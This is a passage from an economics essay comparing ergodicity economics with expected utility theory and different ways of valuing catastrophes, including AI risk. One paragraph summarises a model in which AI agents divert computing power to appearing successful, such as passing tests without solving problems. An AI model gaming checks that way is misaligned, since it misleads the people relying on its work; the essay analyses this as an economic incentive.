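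The gambler would much rather stake an eighth, which makes a hundred rounds worth as much to them as a guaranteed gain of 36 percent. Yet a Kelly bettor, who stakes a quarter, has a 62 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes an eighth after 100 rounds, an 80 percent chance after 1,000 and a 99.7 percent chance after 10,000. The Kelly bettor falls behind only in histories with heavy losses, which become rarer but also worse as play continues, and a person with γ = 2 cares most about those histories.

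In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a 1971 article in the same collection, Samuelson describes how the law of large numbers has repeatedly tempted people to think otherwise. The law makes the average growth rate more predictable over time, but final wealth becomes less predictable. For an investment with yearly volatility σ, the average growth rate over T years has a standard deviation of σ/√T, while the logarithm of final wealth has one of σ√T. With a volatility of 20 percent, the standard deviation of the growth rate over a century is only about 2 percentage points, but one standard deviation of good or bad luck still multiplies or divides final wealth by more than seven.

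This distinction helps clarify a later dispute. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply*, read them as claiming that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and answer that uncertainty in that setting is large. Both descriptions can be true, because wealth can remain very uncertain even when the growth rate has no measurable uncertainty.

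Samuelson's argument also applies to people who like risk more than a Kelly bettor does, and there it is harder to accept. A teaching handout by Fight Finance gives his 1971 example of an investment that turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. Someone who invests everything each round loses about 10 percent a round in the long run. But an investor whose utility is the square root of wealth values each round as much as a guaranteed 20 percent gain. This investor would rather play a hundred rounds starting with one dollar than receive $80 million for certain, despite an 82 percent chance of ending with less than the dollar. Peters would call that absurd, and many people would agree. The example is a good argument against square-root utility for repeated gambles, but it doesn't show that utility should be logarithmic, since a gambler with γ = 2 would refuse the investment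 too.

Defenders of Kelly betting in finance usually make a more modest case. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, treats it as a strategy for maximising expected logarithmic utility. Its advantages include the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach large, distant wealth goals. Its drawbacks include very large bets when the short-term odds look good. Samuelson could have accepted these advantages as reasons to use the rule for someone whose goals it suits.

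Peters and Adamou go further and argue that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", because utility itself may not be ergodic. If utility is linear in wealth, for example, it behaves just as wealth does in the coin toss. They conclude that a person who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches how wealth grows. This is not true in general, because the wealth of the gambler with γ = 2, who stakes an eighth, grows by almost 0.5 percent a round in the long run, so their utility almost certainly rises towards its ceiling.

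### Is the rule just logarithmic utility?

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. An investor keeps a fraction θ of wealth in a risky asset with expected return m and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset with return r. In the long run, wealth grows at

r + (m − r)θ − σ²θ²/2.

The last term is the price of volatility when returns compound. Growth is fastest when θ = (m − r)/σ². An investor who maximises expected utility with risk aversion γ chooses θ to maximise

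r + (m − r)θ − γσ²θ²/2,

which gives θ = (m − r)/(γσ²). The two answers agree only when γ = 1.

Suppose stocks return 7 percent on average with a volatility of 20 percent, and the safe asset returns 2 percent. The growth-optimal investor borrows to put 125 percent of their wealth into stocks, while an investor with γ = 2 puts in 62.5 percent. Long-run growth is 5.1 percent a year for the first investor and 4.3 percent for the second, but the first has to wait about 700 years for a 95 percent chance of being ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, published in *Management Science*, shows that the growth-optimal strategy can take a very large number of rounds to pull ahead when risk is high, but can do so in a moderate number when risk is low.

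Peters and Adamou accept the overlap with expected utility theory and count it in their favour, because that theory leaves the choice of utility function open. Toda concedes that pointing out the overlap will not persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory. But he criticizes Peters for citing a 1974 paper by Robert Merton and Samuelson in support of the growth rule, when that paper warned against replacing a person's own utility function with the logarithm.

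The overlap matters more for a social planner than for an investor, because the planner's γ also reflects attitudes to inequality, which we cannot determine from facts about how wealth compounds.

### What does expected utility theory assume?

Peters's most ambitious claim is that economics rests on a hidden assumption of ergodicity. He objects that he cannot receive the average of what happens to his copies in parallel worlds. In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory does not require him to. The theory covers choices that one person makes once, and it assumes nothing about how processes develop over time.

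The standard justification comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, usually stated as four axioms, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
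- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change which one the person prefers.

To see how the axioms produce an average, suppose outcomes range from ruin at worst to the best possible future. The continuity axiom implies that life at today's level is exactly as good as a gamble with some chance of the best future and ruin otherwise. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, that chance is 86 percent, or six in seven, so life at today's level has a utility of 0.86 on a scale from 0 for ruin to 1 for the best future. By the independence axiom, the person can replace every outcome in a gamble with an equally good chance of the best future. An even chance of today's life or the best future is therefore as good as a 93 percent chance of the best future, because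 93 is the average of 86 and 100.

So expected utility is a probability in an equivalent gamble. It isn't an amount of welfare that anyone receives, and the argument doesn't involve repetition, parallel worlds or sharing with other people. Doctor and colleagues are right that expected utility theory doesn't need ergodicity. Peters's theory does, because he wants to equate an expected growth rate with a growth rate over time.

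Peters and Adamou now offer growth optimality as an alternative foundation that starts from wealth instead of psychology. They also cite a review of about seventy years of research, which found that expected utility theory and related theories predict behaviour poorly. Doctor and colleagues agree that people often violate expected utility theory. Economists have known this for decades, and many have turned to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Neither the alternative foundation nor the poor predictions show that anyone assumed ergodicity.

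Ergodicity economics also still relies on psychology, because Peters and Adamou describe their rule as a preference for more wealth over less once time has reduced the uncertainty. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, makes the role of preferences explicit by working out which axioms a person's preferences must satisfy if that person maximises long-run growth.

### Why does ergodicity not select a single rule?

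In the coin toss, the percentage change in wealth is ergodic. Over many rounds it averages 5 percent, its expected value, even while the gambler goes broke. A gambler who maximised this average would stake everything. Ergodicity alone therefore gives no reason to maximise the average logarithm of the growth factor instead of the average percentage change.

Peters and Adamou's "time interpretation" of expected utility adds further conditions. They look for a transformation v(x) that rises whenever wealth x rises, and whose changes are independent from one period to the next and follow the same distribution. When wealth compounds, only the logarithm meets these conditions, up to a choice of scale and zero point.

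In their continuous-time version, wealth x has an average drift a(x) and random fluctuations of size b(x). The slope of v, and so of the best utility function, must be proportional to 1/b(x). If fluctuations shrink as people get richer, v curves upward and risk-seeking people do best, because wealth is hard to lose once they have it.

The drift has to fit as well. A suitable v exists only if

a(x) = b(x) × [k + b′(x)/2]

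for some constant k. Many ordinary situations fail this test. Someone with a salary and a stock fund has fluctuations proportional to wealth, so the condition requires the drift to be proportional to wealth too. The salary adds a fixed amount to the drift, and no transformation fits exactly. The logarithm is still a good approximation for someone whose salary is small compared with their investments, but most people are not in that position.

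### What about spending the money?

Toda asks what the growth rule implies for a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement. In each period before the last, the person earns an income, decides how much to spend and divides the rest between a safe and a risky asset. Economists know how to solve this problem. Suppose someone earns 60 in youth, 60 in middle age and nothing in retirement, with no interest and no impatience. A person with any degree of risk aversion will spend 40 in each period. Someone who wanted only to grow their wealth would spend nothing.

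Doctor and colleagues likewise object that people want money at particular times, such as while raising children, and not only as a large sum at the end of their lives. They add that growth rates are undefined for non-quantitative outcomes.

Peters and Adamou have answered part of Toda's complaint, which was that Peters had promised a theory for other patterns of wealth growth but not delivered it. Their 2026 paper provides one. They also list work on discounting, insurance and asset prices. But nobody spends anything in the 2026 model, so it can't be used to solve the saving problem. Solving that problem would require a way to compare consumption now with consumption later, which is what a utility function provides.

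Toda's charge of pseudoscience is harder to defend. He argues that the programme has produced few testable predictions, though he accepts that the investment formula above is one. Peters and his colleagues have since made numerical predictions about risk-taking and registered a test in advance.

### What have the experiments found?

If people maximise long-run growth, they should act as if γ = 0 when gains and losses add, and as if γ = 1 when they multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 participants in Copenhagen. On each of two days, participants began with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched abstract images change their balance. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other each multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to two. Participants then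 made 312 choices between coin tosses, each with two images as its possible outcomes. They did not see the results, and at the end of the day the experimenters applied ten of them, chosen at random, to the balance.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, ran a larger version of the experiment in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). They registered the design and analysis in advance and changed several features that critics had questioned. Participants could see their balance throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and the final payment was proportional to it.

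| | Prediction | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | | 312 | 160 |
| Most likely γ, additive gambles | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Most likely γ, multiplicative gambles | 1 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants whose γ was higher for multiplicative gambles | All | All | All |

The close match is impressive, especially as Skjold and colleagues excluded people with training in quantitative subjects. People who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44), but the type of gamble had a much larger effect than these individual differences. Skjold and colleagues also reanalysed the 2021 data and data from a pilot study, and both datasets favoured the growth model over a fixed γ.

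Other results fit the theory less well. Meder and colleagues separately analysed the 25 choices in each session where linear and logarithmic utility predict different decisions. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 percent of the time with multiplicative gambles, as predicted, but they also took it 49 percent of the time with additive gambles, where the theory predicted they would mostly avoid it. In the experiment reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), participants became more cautious with multiplicative gambles only under time pressure, according to Skjold and colleagues. Skjold and colleagues also describe an earlier betting game in which people staked about 15 percent of their money on average, compared with a growth-optimal 20 percent, though individuals varied widely.

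Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the 2021 study because the experimenters limited how much participants could win or lose, so the gambles were not purely additive or multiplicative. They also argued that compounding is harder to do in one's head, and that people tend to avoid gambles they find unclear, which could look like a higher γ. The 2026 design addresses some of these problems by showing participants their balance and removing limits from the learning phase, but it still controls extreme balances while they are choosing.

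Their most important criticism is that the growth model outperformed a misapplied version of expected utility theory. Meder and colleagues applied a single utility curve to the balance after each choice, as though participants received that money at once. But participants were paid only at the end, so the theory should apply to the final payment. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, test one specific interpretation of the theory.

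The difference could account for much of the result. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility for the final payment, holds 1,000 points and expects to gain another 9,000 in later additive rounds. The person would accept an even chance of gaining 450 or losing 400 points, because the final total would be 10,450 or 9,600. If later rounds will instead multiply the balance by ten, the same gamble leads to 14,500 or 6,000 points, and the person would refuse it. An observer who looked only at the current balance would conclude that the person's utility function had changed, although it had not. The experiments do not rule out this explanation, even if few participants did the arithmetic consciously.

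Short games also make it hard to tell the theories apart. In simulations from *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), some risk-seeking players finish a finite game ahead of the growth-optimal player through luck. The growth-optimal player would eventually overtake them, but the game might have to run much longer.

Meder and colleagues claim only that growth-optimal behaviour is possible under certain laboratory conditions. Even a perfect result would be little evidence of what a planner ought to do. As Doctor and colleagues point out, people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but that is no reason for health officials to underestimate an epidemic. The participants also never faced anything like ruin, because they could not end up owing money and still received a fee for taking part if their balance fell to zero.

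### Which objections still matter for extinction?

Samuelson conceded that the growth-optimal bettor is almost certain to come out ahead. Under a constant hazard of extinction, no policy has even that advantage. His objection still applies, because two planners who agree on all the probabilities may accept different risks.

The continuity axiom matters much more here. In expected utility theory, it implies that if a planner prefers a great future to an ordinary one, some sufficiently small chance of ruin is worth accepting to get it. The growth rule violates this axiom because it scores any repeated chance of ruin at minus infinity. Background risks give the safer policy the same score, so the rule can't rank it above the riskier one, though some people might welcome the rule as a firm refusal to gamble with humanity.

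Doctor and colleagues give an example in which the growth rule favours certain destitution, even without an infinite loss. A person starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes for three rounds. The first multiplies wealth by one thousandth each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth each round by ten with a probability of 99.99 percent, and otherwise by 10^−200,000. After three rounds, it leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97 percent. Measured in powers of ten, expected growth is −3 a round for the first process and about −19 for the second, so the growth rule favours the first.

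A defender could answer that the rule applies only to long sequences, but the disaster in the second process takes 10,000 rounds on average to arrive. A society that chose the first process to avoid later destitution would be destitute throughout that time.

Changing the transformation does not help. Peters and Adamou's examples assume that wealth changes without sudden jumps, but extinction is a jump from prosperity to nothing. If v is minus infinity at zero wealth, as the logarithm is, the tie between policies remains. If v is finite there, it stops changing after ruin, and its average growth over an endless future is zero under every such policy. The ranking fails in both cases because an average over an endless future gives no weight to how long or how well people lived before extinction.

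The saving problem also arises on a larger scale when a society spends part of its income on AI safety. It gives up consumption today for a better chance of surviving to consume in the future. Jones can calculate how much it should spend because his model, unlike the growth rule, puts a value on consumption in each period and on being alive to enjoy it.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford objects to the proposal to combine expected values with time averages. The two approaches are incompatible in general, so anyone who combines them needs a positive reason to use the growth rule in ethical decisions. Avoiding paradoxes like Cowen's bet is not enough, because a planner with bounded utility also avoids them and can still tell a large risk of extinction from a tiny one.

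## How do the two structures price a catastrophe that people survive?

A pandemic, a financial collapse or several degrees of global warming could do enormous damage without ending humanity. Survivors keep part of their future, so the loss is smaller than the whole continuation value, and a modeller must decide how to combine the harm with consumption. Multiplying often makes the harm from such catastrophes look smaller than adding does.

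### Taking a share of consumption or subtracting from utility

Weitzman writes the two forms of climate damage as utility functions for a planner with γ = 2. C is consumption, T is warming in degrees Celsius, and h sets how harmful warming is. In the multiplicative form, warming has the same effect as a cut in consumption:

U = −(1/C) × (1 + hT²).

In the additive form, warming lowers utility directly:

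U = −1/C − hT².

The two formulas give the same number at today's level of consumption, C = 1, so a modeller can't use what warming costs people at today's income to choose between them.

Economists often measure a harm by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avoid it. To find that share, w, set the utility of paying and having no warming equal to the utility of keeping the money and living with the warming:

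−1/[(1 − w)C] = U(C, T).

The multiplicative form gives w = hT² / (1 + hT²), and the additive form gives w = hCT² / (1 + hCT²). Consumption, C, appears only in the additive formula, so the share w rises as people grow richer only under that form.

Weitzman then asks what people today would pay to spare their descendants. Giving up a share W of today's consumption costs W/(1 − W) units of utility. Removing the warming at date t gives descendants hT²/C(t) units in the multiplicative form and hT² in the additive one. With consumption growing at rate g and pure time preference θ, the cost and the discounted benefit are equal when

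W/(1 − W) = e^(−(g+θ)t) × hT² (multiplicative),

W/(1 − W) = e^(−θt) × hT² (additive).

Weitzman's example assumes no pure time preference and consumption growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years, which makes people 20 times richer. He sets h so that people at today's income would give up 2 percent of consumption to avoid 2°C of warming. To prevent 4°C of warming in 150 years, people today would pay 7.5 percent of their consumption under the additive form but only 0.4 percent under the multiplicative form. Under the multiplicative form, they would pay 7.5 percent to prevent 18°C of warming.

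### How γ changes the comparison

When warming takes a fixed share of consumption, people 20 times richer than today's lose 20 times as many goods. But at γ = 2 each good adds only 1/400 as much utility as it would today, so they lose 1/20 as much utility. In general, the utility lost when consumption falls by a given share is proportional to C^(1−γ).

At γ = 1 this cost doesn't depend on income at all, because

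log[(1 − d)C] = log C + log(1 − d).

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), taking a share d of consumption is the same as subtracting a constant from utility, so the two forms agree. The distinction matters at the higher values of γ that make Jones's planner cautious about AI.

"Additive" is also ambiguous, since some models subtract a harm from income and others subtract it from utility. The table is for a harm that people today would give up 2 percent of consumption to avoid. It shows the share people would give up at other levels of consumption if γ = 2.

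| What the harm takes | Half as rich as today | Today | 10 times richer | 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of money | 4% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| A fixed share of consumption | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A fixed amount of utility | 1% | 2% | 17% | 67% |

If people grow richer, subtracting money gives the harm the least weight, subtracting utility gives it the most, and the multiplicative form falls in between. If they grow poorer, the order reverses. The multiplicative form would therefore give a harm that follows an economic collapse more weight than subtracting utility would.

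### What the choice does to climate policy

In *An Even Sterner Review* (2008), Sterner and Persson tested the effect in DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. In the usual version, an extra dollar of material goods makes up for a dollar of climate damage of any kind. Sterner and Persson added an environmental good representing things like biodiversity and clean water. It provides a tenth of people's utility today, and warming depletes it.

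They also assumed that people cannot easily replace this good. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so when the good's relative price rises by 1 percent, people buy only 0.5 percent less of it relative to other goods. All the runs in the table assume the same damage at today's income, about 2 percent of GDP for 2.5°C of warming.

| Pure time preference | Can material goods replace environmental losses? | Carbon dioxide in 2100 | Warming |
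|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, falling slowly | Yes | Over 600 ppm | Eventually above 3.5°C |
| 3% a year, falling slowly | Only partly | About 450 ppm | Slightly above 2°C, then falling |
| 0.1% a year | Yes | Just under 450 ppm | About 2°C |

Limited substitution changed the best policy about as much as cutting the rate of pure time preference from 3 to 0.1 percent, and that rate had been the main subject of dispute among climate economists.

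The reason is that goods that stay scarce become more valuable as everything else becomes abundant. Sterner and Persson give the example of domestic servants. Perhaps 5 percent of people employed maids a century or two ago, and the share has not risen as incomes grew, because maids' wages grew at least as fast.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. When Sterner and Persson raised it to 1, emissions were close to those in the standard model. Weitzman points out that with an elasticity of 0.5 and γ = 2, their utility function equals his additive form. At an elasticity of 1, environmental quality multiplies consumption inside the utility function. Modelers who choose between adding and multiplying are therefore making a claim about how easily people can replace what they lose.

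That claim is hard to test. Sterner and Persson concede that nobody has a good estimate for anything as broad as "environmental goods". They expect the least replaceable goods to dominate in the long run, because those goods make up a growing share of what people value. Weitzman declines to choose between the two forms. He later derived a more general utility function from two axioms about risk aversion. Both forms are special cases of it, so the axioms do not determine which one is right.

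In both forms the harm grows with the square of the temperature, so the expected harm depends on how widely possible temperatures spread. Weitzman argues that the usual explanation for why scientists cannot rule out very high warming implies an infinite variance in temperature in the long run. Economic growth steadily reduces the weight of that harm in the multiplicative form, but in the additive form only pure time preference does. He shows that if there is a tiny chance that the right rate of time preference is close to zero, the expected harm grows without limit. Real temperatures have limits, so the infinite result mainly shows how much the estimate depends on outcomes nobody has observed.

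### Why willingness to pay does not add up

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when each catastrophe takes a share of consumption, a government facing several possible catastrophes can go badly wrong by valuing the prevention of each one separately and adding up the results.

In the simplest example, consumption is 1 today and would be 1 at a later date, but two catastrophes are certain to happen in between. Each halves consumption, leaving a quarter. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is later consumption. Preventing a catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption at both dates.

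| Catastrophes prevented | Later consumption, before costs | Welfare if prevention is free | Welfare if each costs 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides these negative numbers by 1 − w. Society would therefore pay up to 40 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, since −3/0.6 = −5. Since −2/0.4 = −5, it would pay up to 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the 80 percent given by doubling the amount for one.

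If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent, each looks worth preventing on its own, because society would give up 40 percent to prevent it. But it is best to prevent exactly one. After society has paid 40 percent to prevent the first, going to 60 percent to prevent both means giving up a third of what is left. Preventing the second is therefore worth about 33 percent, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.

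Society would pay the same 33 percent to prevent the second catastrophe if it were the only one it had ever faced. The other catastrophe raises this to 40 percent by acting as background risk, a danger that remains whatever society does about the second. Background risk leaves people with less consumption to lose, which makes prevention less valuable, but it also makes them poorer, so each unit they lose matters more. The second effect is larger when γ is above 1.

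With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. Preventing either catastrophe is worth 29 percent of consumption whether or not the other exists. Preventing both is worth 50 percent rather than 58, because the remaining shares of consumption multiply, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Martin and Pindyck prove that in this case the ordinary rule works, so society should prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost.

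The result also depends on how the costs combine. In the example, the second payment takes 35 percent of what remains after the first, leaving society with 42 percent of its consumption. If the payments instead added up to 70 percent, preventing both catastrophes would give a welfare of −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Choosing among many catastrophes

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once. They summarize the result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the share of consumption that preventing a catastrophe is worth and τ the share that it costs. When γ = 2, define B = w/(1 − w) and K = τ/(1 − τ). The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one that maximises

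(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

The benefits add because the catastrophes arrive independently, so eliminating one removes a separate term from the total risk. The costs multiply because each payment comes out of what remains after the other payments.

This rule can favour preventing lesser catastrophes but not the worst one. Suppose that preventing catastrophe X is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing Y and Z is worth 37.5 percent each and costs 20 percent each. Preventing X alone gives a score of 1.33, and preventing all three gives 1.37. The best choice is to prevent Y and Z but not X, which gives 1.41. A government that started with the most serious threat and worked down the list would miss this option.

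Small catastrophes can have the same effect if there are enough of them. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 at γ = 2, 9 at γ = 3 and 6 at γ = 4, however many remain.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using numbers they stress are rough. At γ = 2, preventing all seven is worth 34 percent of consumption, although the values of preventing each one separately add up to 46 percent. Under the rule, society should prevent pandemics, floods, storms, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. The climate catastrophe is added because its assumed damage is rare but severe, and a planner with a higher γ puts more weight on severe losses.

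The ranking may therefore depend as much on γ as on the dangers. A more robust conclusion is that nobody can judge a very expensive safety programme without knowing what else society plans to pay for. A policy that addresses several dangers at once is also much more attractive. In the two-catastrophe example, one payment of 35 percent that prevented both would raise welfare to −3.08, far above any other option.

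Partial prevention is also worth more than a proportional share of the value of full prevention. In the full model with γ = 2, a society that would pay 40 percent to eliminate a risk would pay 25 percent to halve it.

### Catastrophes that kill some people

Many catastrophes kill people without making the survivors much poorer. The 1918–19 influenza pandemic killed about 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on the survivors' consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) convert such deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

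Like Jones, they start from what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. Estimates of the value of a life range from about 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and they use 7. With γ = 2, one death then lowers welfare as much as cutting one living person's consumption by 88 percent, and killing 5 percent of the population lowers it as much as cutting everyone's consumption by 26 percent.

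If γ = 3, preventing pandemics that arrive every 50 years on average and each kill about 4 percent of people is worth roughly 10 percent of consumption. The figure is 18 percent if such pandemics arrive twice as often and recessions are worse. The background risk of deep recessions accounts for more than a third of each figure. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up at least 70 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI.

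Valuing lives this way becomes less reliable as the death toll rises. People might pay much more to avoid certain death than their choices about small risks suggest. On the other hand, at a multiple of 7, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of American GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that their totals may be too high. But even at a multiple of 2 or 3, preventing pandemics is worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or at least $500 billion a year in the United States. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was about $8 billion in 2018.

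A more serious problem is that Martin and Pindyck's method would badly undervalue lives after an AI boom that made people much richer. It holds the value of a life at a fixed multiple of consumption, which makes death a multiplicative harm. At γ = 2, twenty years of 10 percent growth would shrink the utility lost with each year of life from 7 to about 1. In Jones's calibration, this loss rises as people get richer, because being alive has a value of its own. Martin and Pindyck's method is still reasonable for a pandemic next year.

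### Which AI harms can money make up for?

Some AI catastrophes would mostly destroy income. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to appearing successful, such as by passing a test without solving the problem. Diversion raises the probability q of a common loss, after which workers and owners keep a fraction ρ of their income. On average, people keep 1 − q(1 − ρ) of the income they would have had without the loss.

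That average understates the harm to a cautious planner. A 2 percent chance of losing half of all income is an average loss of 1 percent, but a planner with γ = 2 would give up 2 percent of income to avoid the risk.

Pinter assumes that the loss from a catastrophe reduces profits but not the score an AI agent gets from its unauthorised task. A higher risk of catastrophe therefore makes useful work less rewarding to the agent and encourages more diversion, which raises the risk further. When the model includes saving, the economy gradually rebuilds its stock of AI after a loss, whereas the catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's models reduce consumption permanently. The same percentage loss therefore does far more harm in their framework.

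Other models of AI subtract a sum of money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets the harm to consumers from AI accidents at an amount per unit of AI services sold, and this amount falls as firms invest in safety. This is sensible for accidents that insurers could pay for. The total harm grows with AI sales, but if the amount per unit stays fixed while people grow richer, each accident will seem less and less important.

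The multiplicative assumption enters the analysis of AI through climate models. DICE makes damage proportional to gross production, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) explains. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to that framework and includes a scenario in which AI sets off a new industrial revolution. If γ is above 1, the richer AI makes people in such a scenario, the less utility they lose from each percentage point of climate damage. Losses of species or human life would have to be treated separately.

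Many other possible harms also fit the additive form better. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses lost privacy, misinformation that degrades the information everyone shares, and diffuse damage to society that is hard to trace to one firm. Extra income can buy better security software, but it can't easily make leaked information private again or restore trust in public information. A permanent loss of political freedom would be even harder to offset.

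The choice of structure can decide whether growth ever makes up for the harm. Suppose that AI brings 10 percent growth and a permanent harm that people today would give up half their consumption to avoid, and that γ = 2. If the harm works like losing half of all income, just over seven years of growth make up for it. If it subtracts a fixed amount of utility, no amount of growth is enough, because the harm lowers utility by 1 unit and growth can never add more than 1. With logarithmic utility, just over seven years are enough in both cases.

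A harm can also change in kind as it grows. Sterner and Persson observe that losing half of the world's harvest would cost far more than fifty times as much as losing 1 percent, because hungry people would spend almost everything they had on food. An AI-driven cyberattack that stopped electricity or payments for an hour would cost some income. If it lasted for months, people might be unable to buy essential goods at any price.

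Work is a middle case, because AI could replace people's wages without replacing the other things they get from their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. A third valued their job mainly for its own sake, and about a quarter mainly for the pay.

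These answers are a rough test of the two forms. If losing a job subtracted a fixed amount of utility, and γ were above 1, higher earners should demand a larger percentage of their pay to leave. But 21 percent of low earners, 18 percent of middle earners and 22 percent of high earners refused 120 percent. That flat pattern fits the multiplicative form better.

It is weak evidence about a future in which everyone is richer, though, because high and low earners do different jobs, and a job's status depends partly on what other people earn. Jacobs also asked people about giving up their job while other work was still available. More than half of those who valued work mainly for status said they would look for another job or start a business, but those options might disappear if AI did most paid work.

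## What if the planner is averse to risk over total welfare across time?

Jones's planner, like any planner who adds up period utilities, is neutral towards risk to total welfare. Suppose a society has two periods, each of which can be good (a utility of 1) or bad (a utility of 0). Under the first policy, a coin toss decides which period is good, and the other is bad. Under the second, the toss makes both periods good or both bad. The expected total is 1 under either policy, so Jones's planner is indifferent. Someone who dislikes risk to the total would prefer the first policy, because it guarantees one good period.

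Bommier and colleagues built their model of climate collapse around this risk aversion. They suggest that, for a given expected date of collapse, a planner may especially want to avoid a collapse in the very near future, because it would leave society with hardly any total welfare.

### How a sum becomes a product

Their multiplicative planner maximises the expected value of

U = [1 − e^(−ε × total utility)] / ε,

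where total utility is the sum of the period utilities up to the collapse and ε measures aversion to risk over that sum. When ε is close to zero, U is close to the plain sum.

The name comes from a rule of exponents, which turns the sum into a product:

1 − εU = e^(−εu₁) × e^(−εu₂) × … × e^(−εu_T).

U can never exceed 1/ε, and each good period closes part of the remaining gap to that limit. When the future is certain, ε has no effect, and only the curvature of period utility determines how much the planner evens out consumption over time. Weitzman's multiplicative form of climate damage is unrelated to this model.

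A few common assumptions rule out most alternatives to the exponential. Bommier and colleagues assume that the planner maximises expected utility and that preferences are stationary, which means that choices about the future do not depend on the past or on the calendar date. They also assume separability, which means that when nothing is uncertain, the trade-off between two periods does not depend on welfare in the others. Bommier had earlier proved that only the additive and multiplicative forms satisfy all of these conditions.

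A planner who maximized the expected square root of total utility would violate stationarity. An even chance of twenty more periods or none would be worth five certain periods for a new society, but 9.8 for a society that had already lasted a hundred. With the exponential, past welfare multiplies the term e^(−ε × total utility) by the same factor for every option, so it cannot change the ranking.

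Stationarity also rules out combining this kind of risk aversion with pure time preference. Suppose ε is 0.1, and today's planner gives the next generation's welfare half weight. The next generation can choose between 7 units for certain and an even chance of 20 or none. It values the gamble at 5.7 units and refuses. Today's planner counts the 20 units as only 10, so risk matters less. She values the gamble at 7.6 of the next generation's units and would accept it. A multiplicative planner therefore has no pure time preference. In the 2015 journal version, Bommier and colleagues present the two forms as opposite extremes of a wider family called risk-sensitive preferences. Other planners in that family can combine risk aversion with pure time preference, but they don't maximise expected utility.

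### The same interest rate but a different price for survival

Bommier and colleagues first compare the two planners in an economy with a constant hazard μ that nobody can change. The long-run interest rate there equals the planner's discount rate, which for the additive planner is μ + θ, the hazard plus pure time preference.

The multiplicative planner also discounts, at the rate μ + εu. Extra consumption today raises total welfare even in histories that end early. Because those histories have the least total welfare, a planner averse to risk over the total values an addition most there, and so puts more weight on early consumption. If ε is set so that εu = θ, the two planners choose the same long-run interest rate, capital and consumption. In simulations they also respond almost identically to a sudden 5 percent rise in productivity, so an economist who observed only ordinary saving and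 investment could hardly tell them apart.

Now suppose that society can pay to make the hazard slightly lower today. The price each planner will pay is the continuation value divided by the value of one more unit of consumption. With constant consumption and a constant hazard, both planners have the same continuation value:

u / (μ + θ).

For the additive planner, another unit of consumption is worth u'(c), so the price of a cut in the hazard is

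u / [(μ + θ) × u'(c)].

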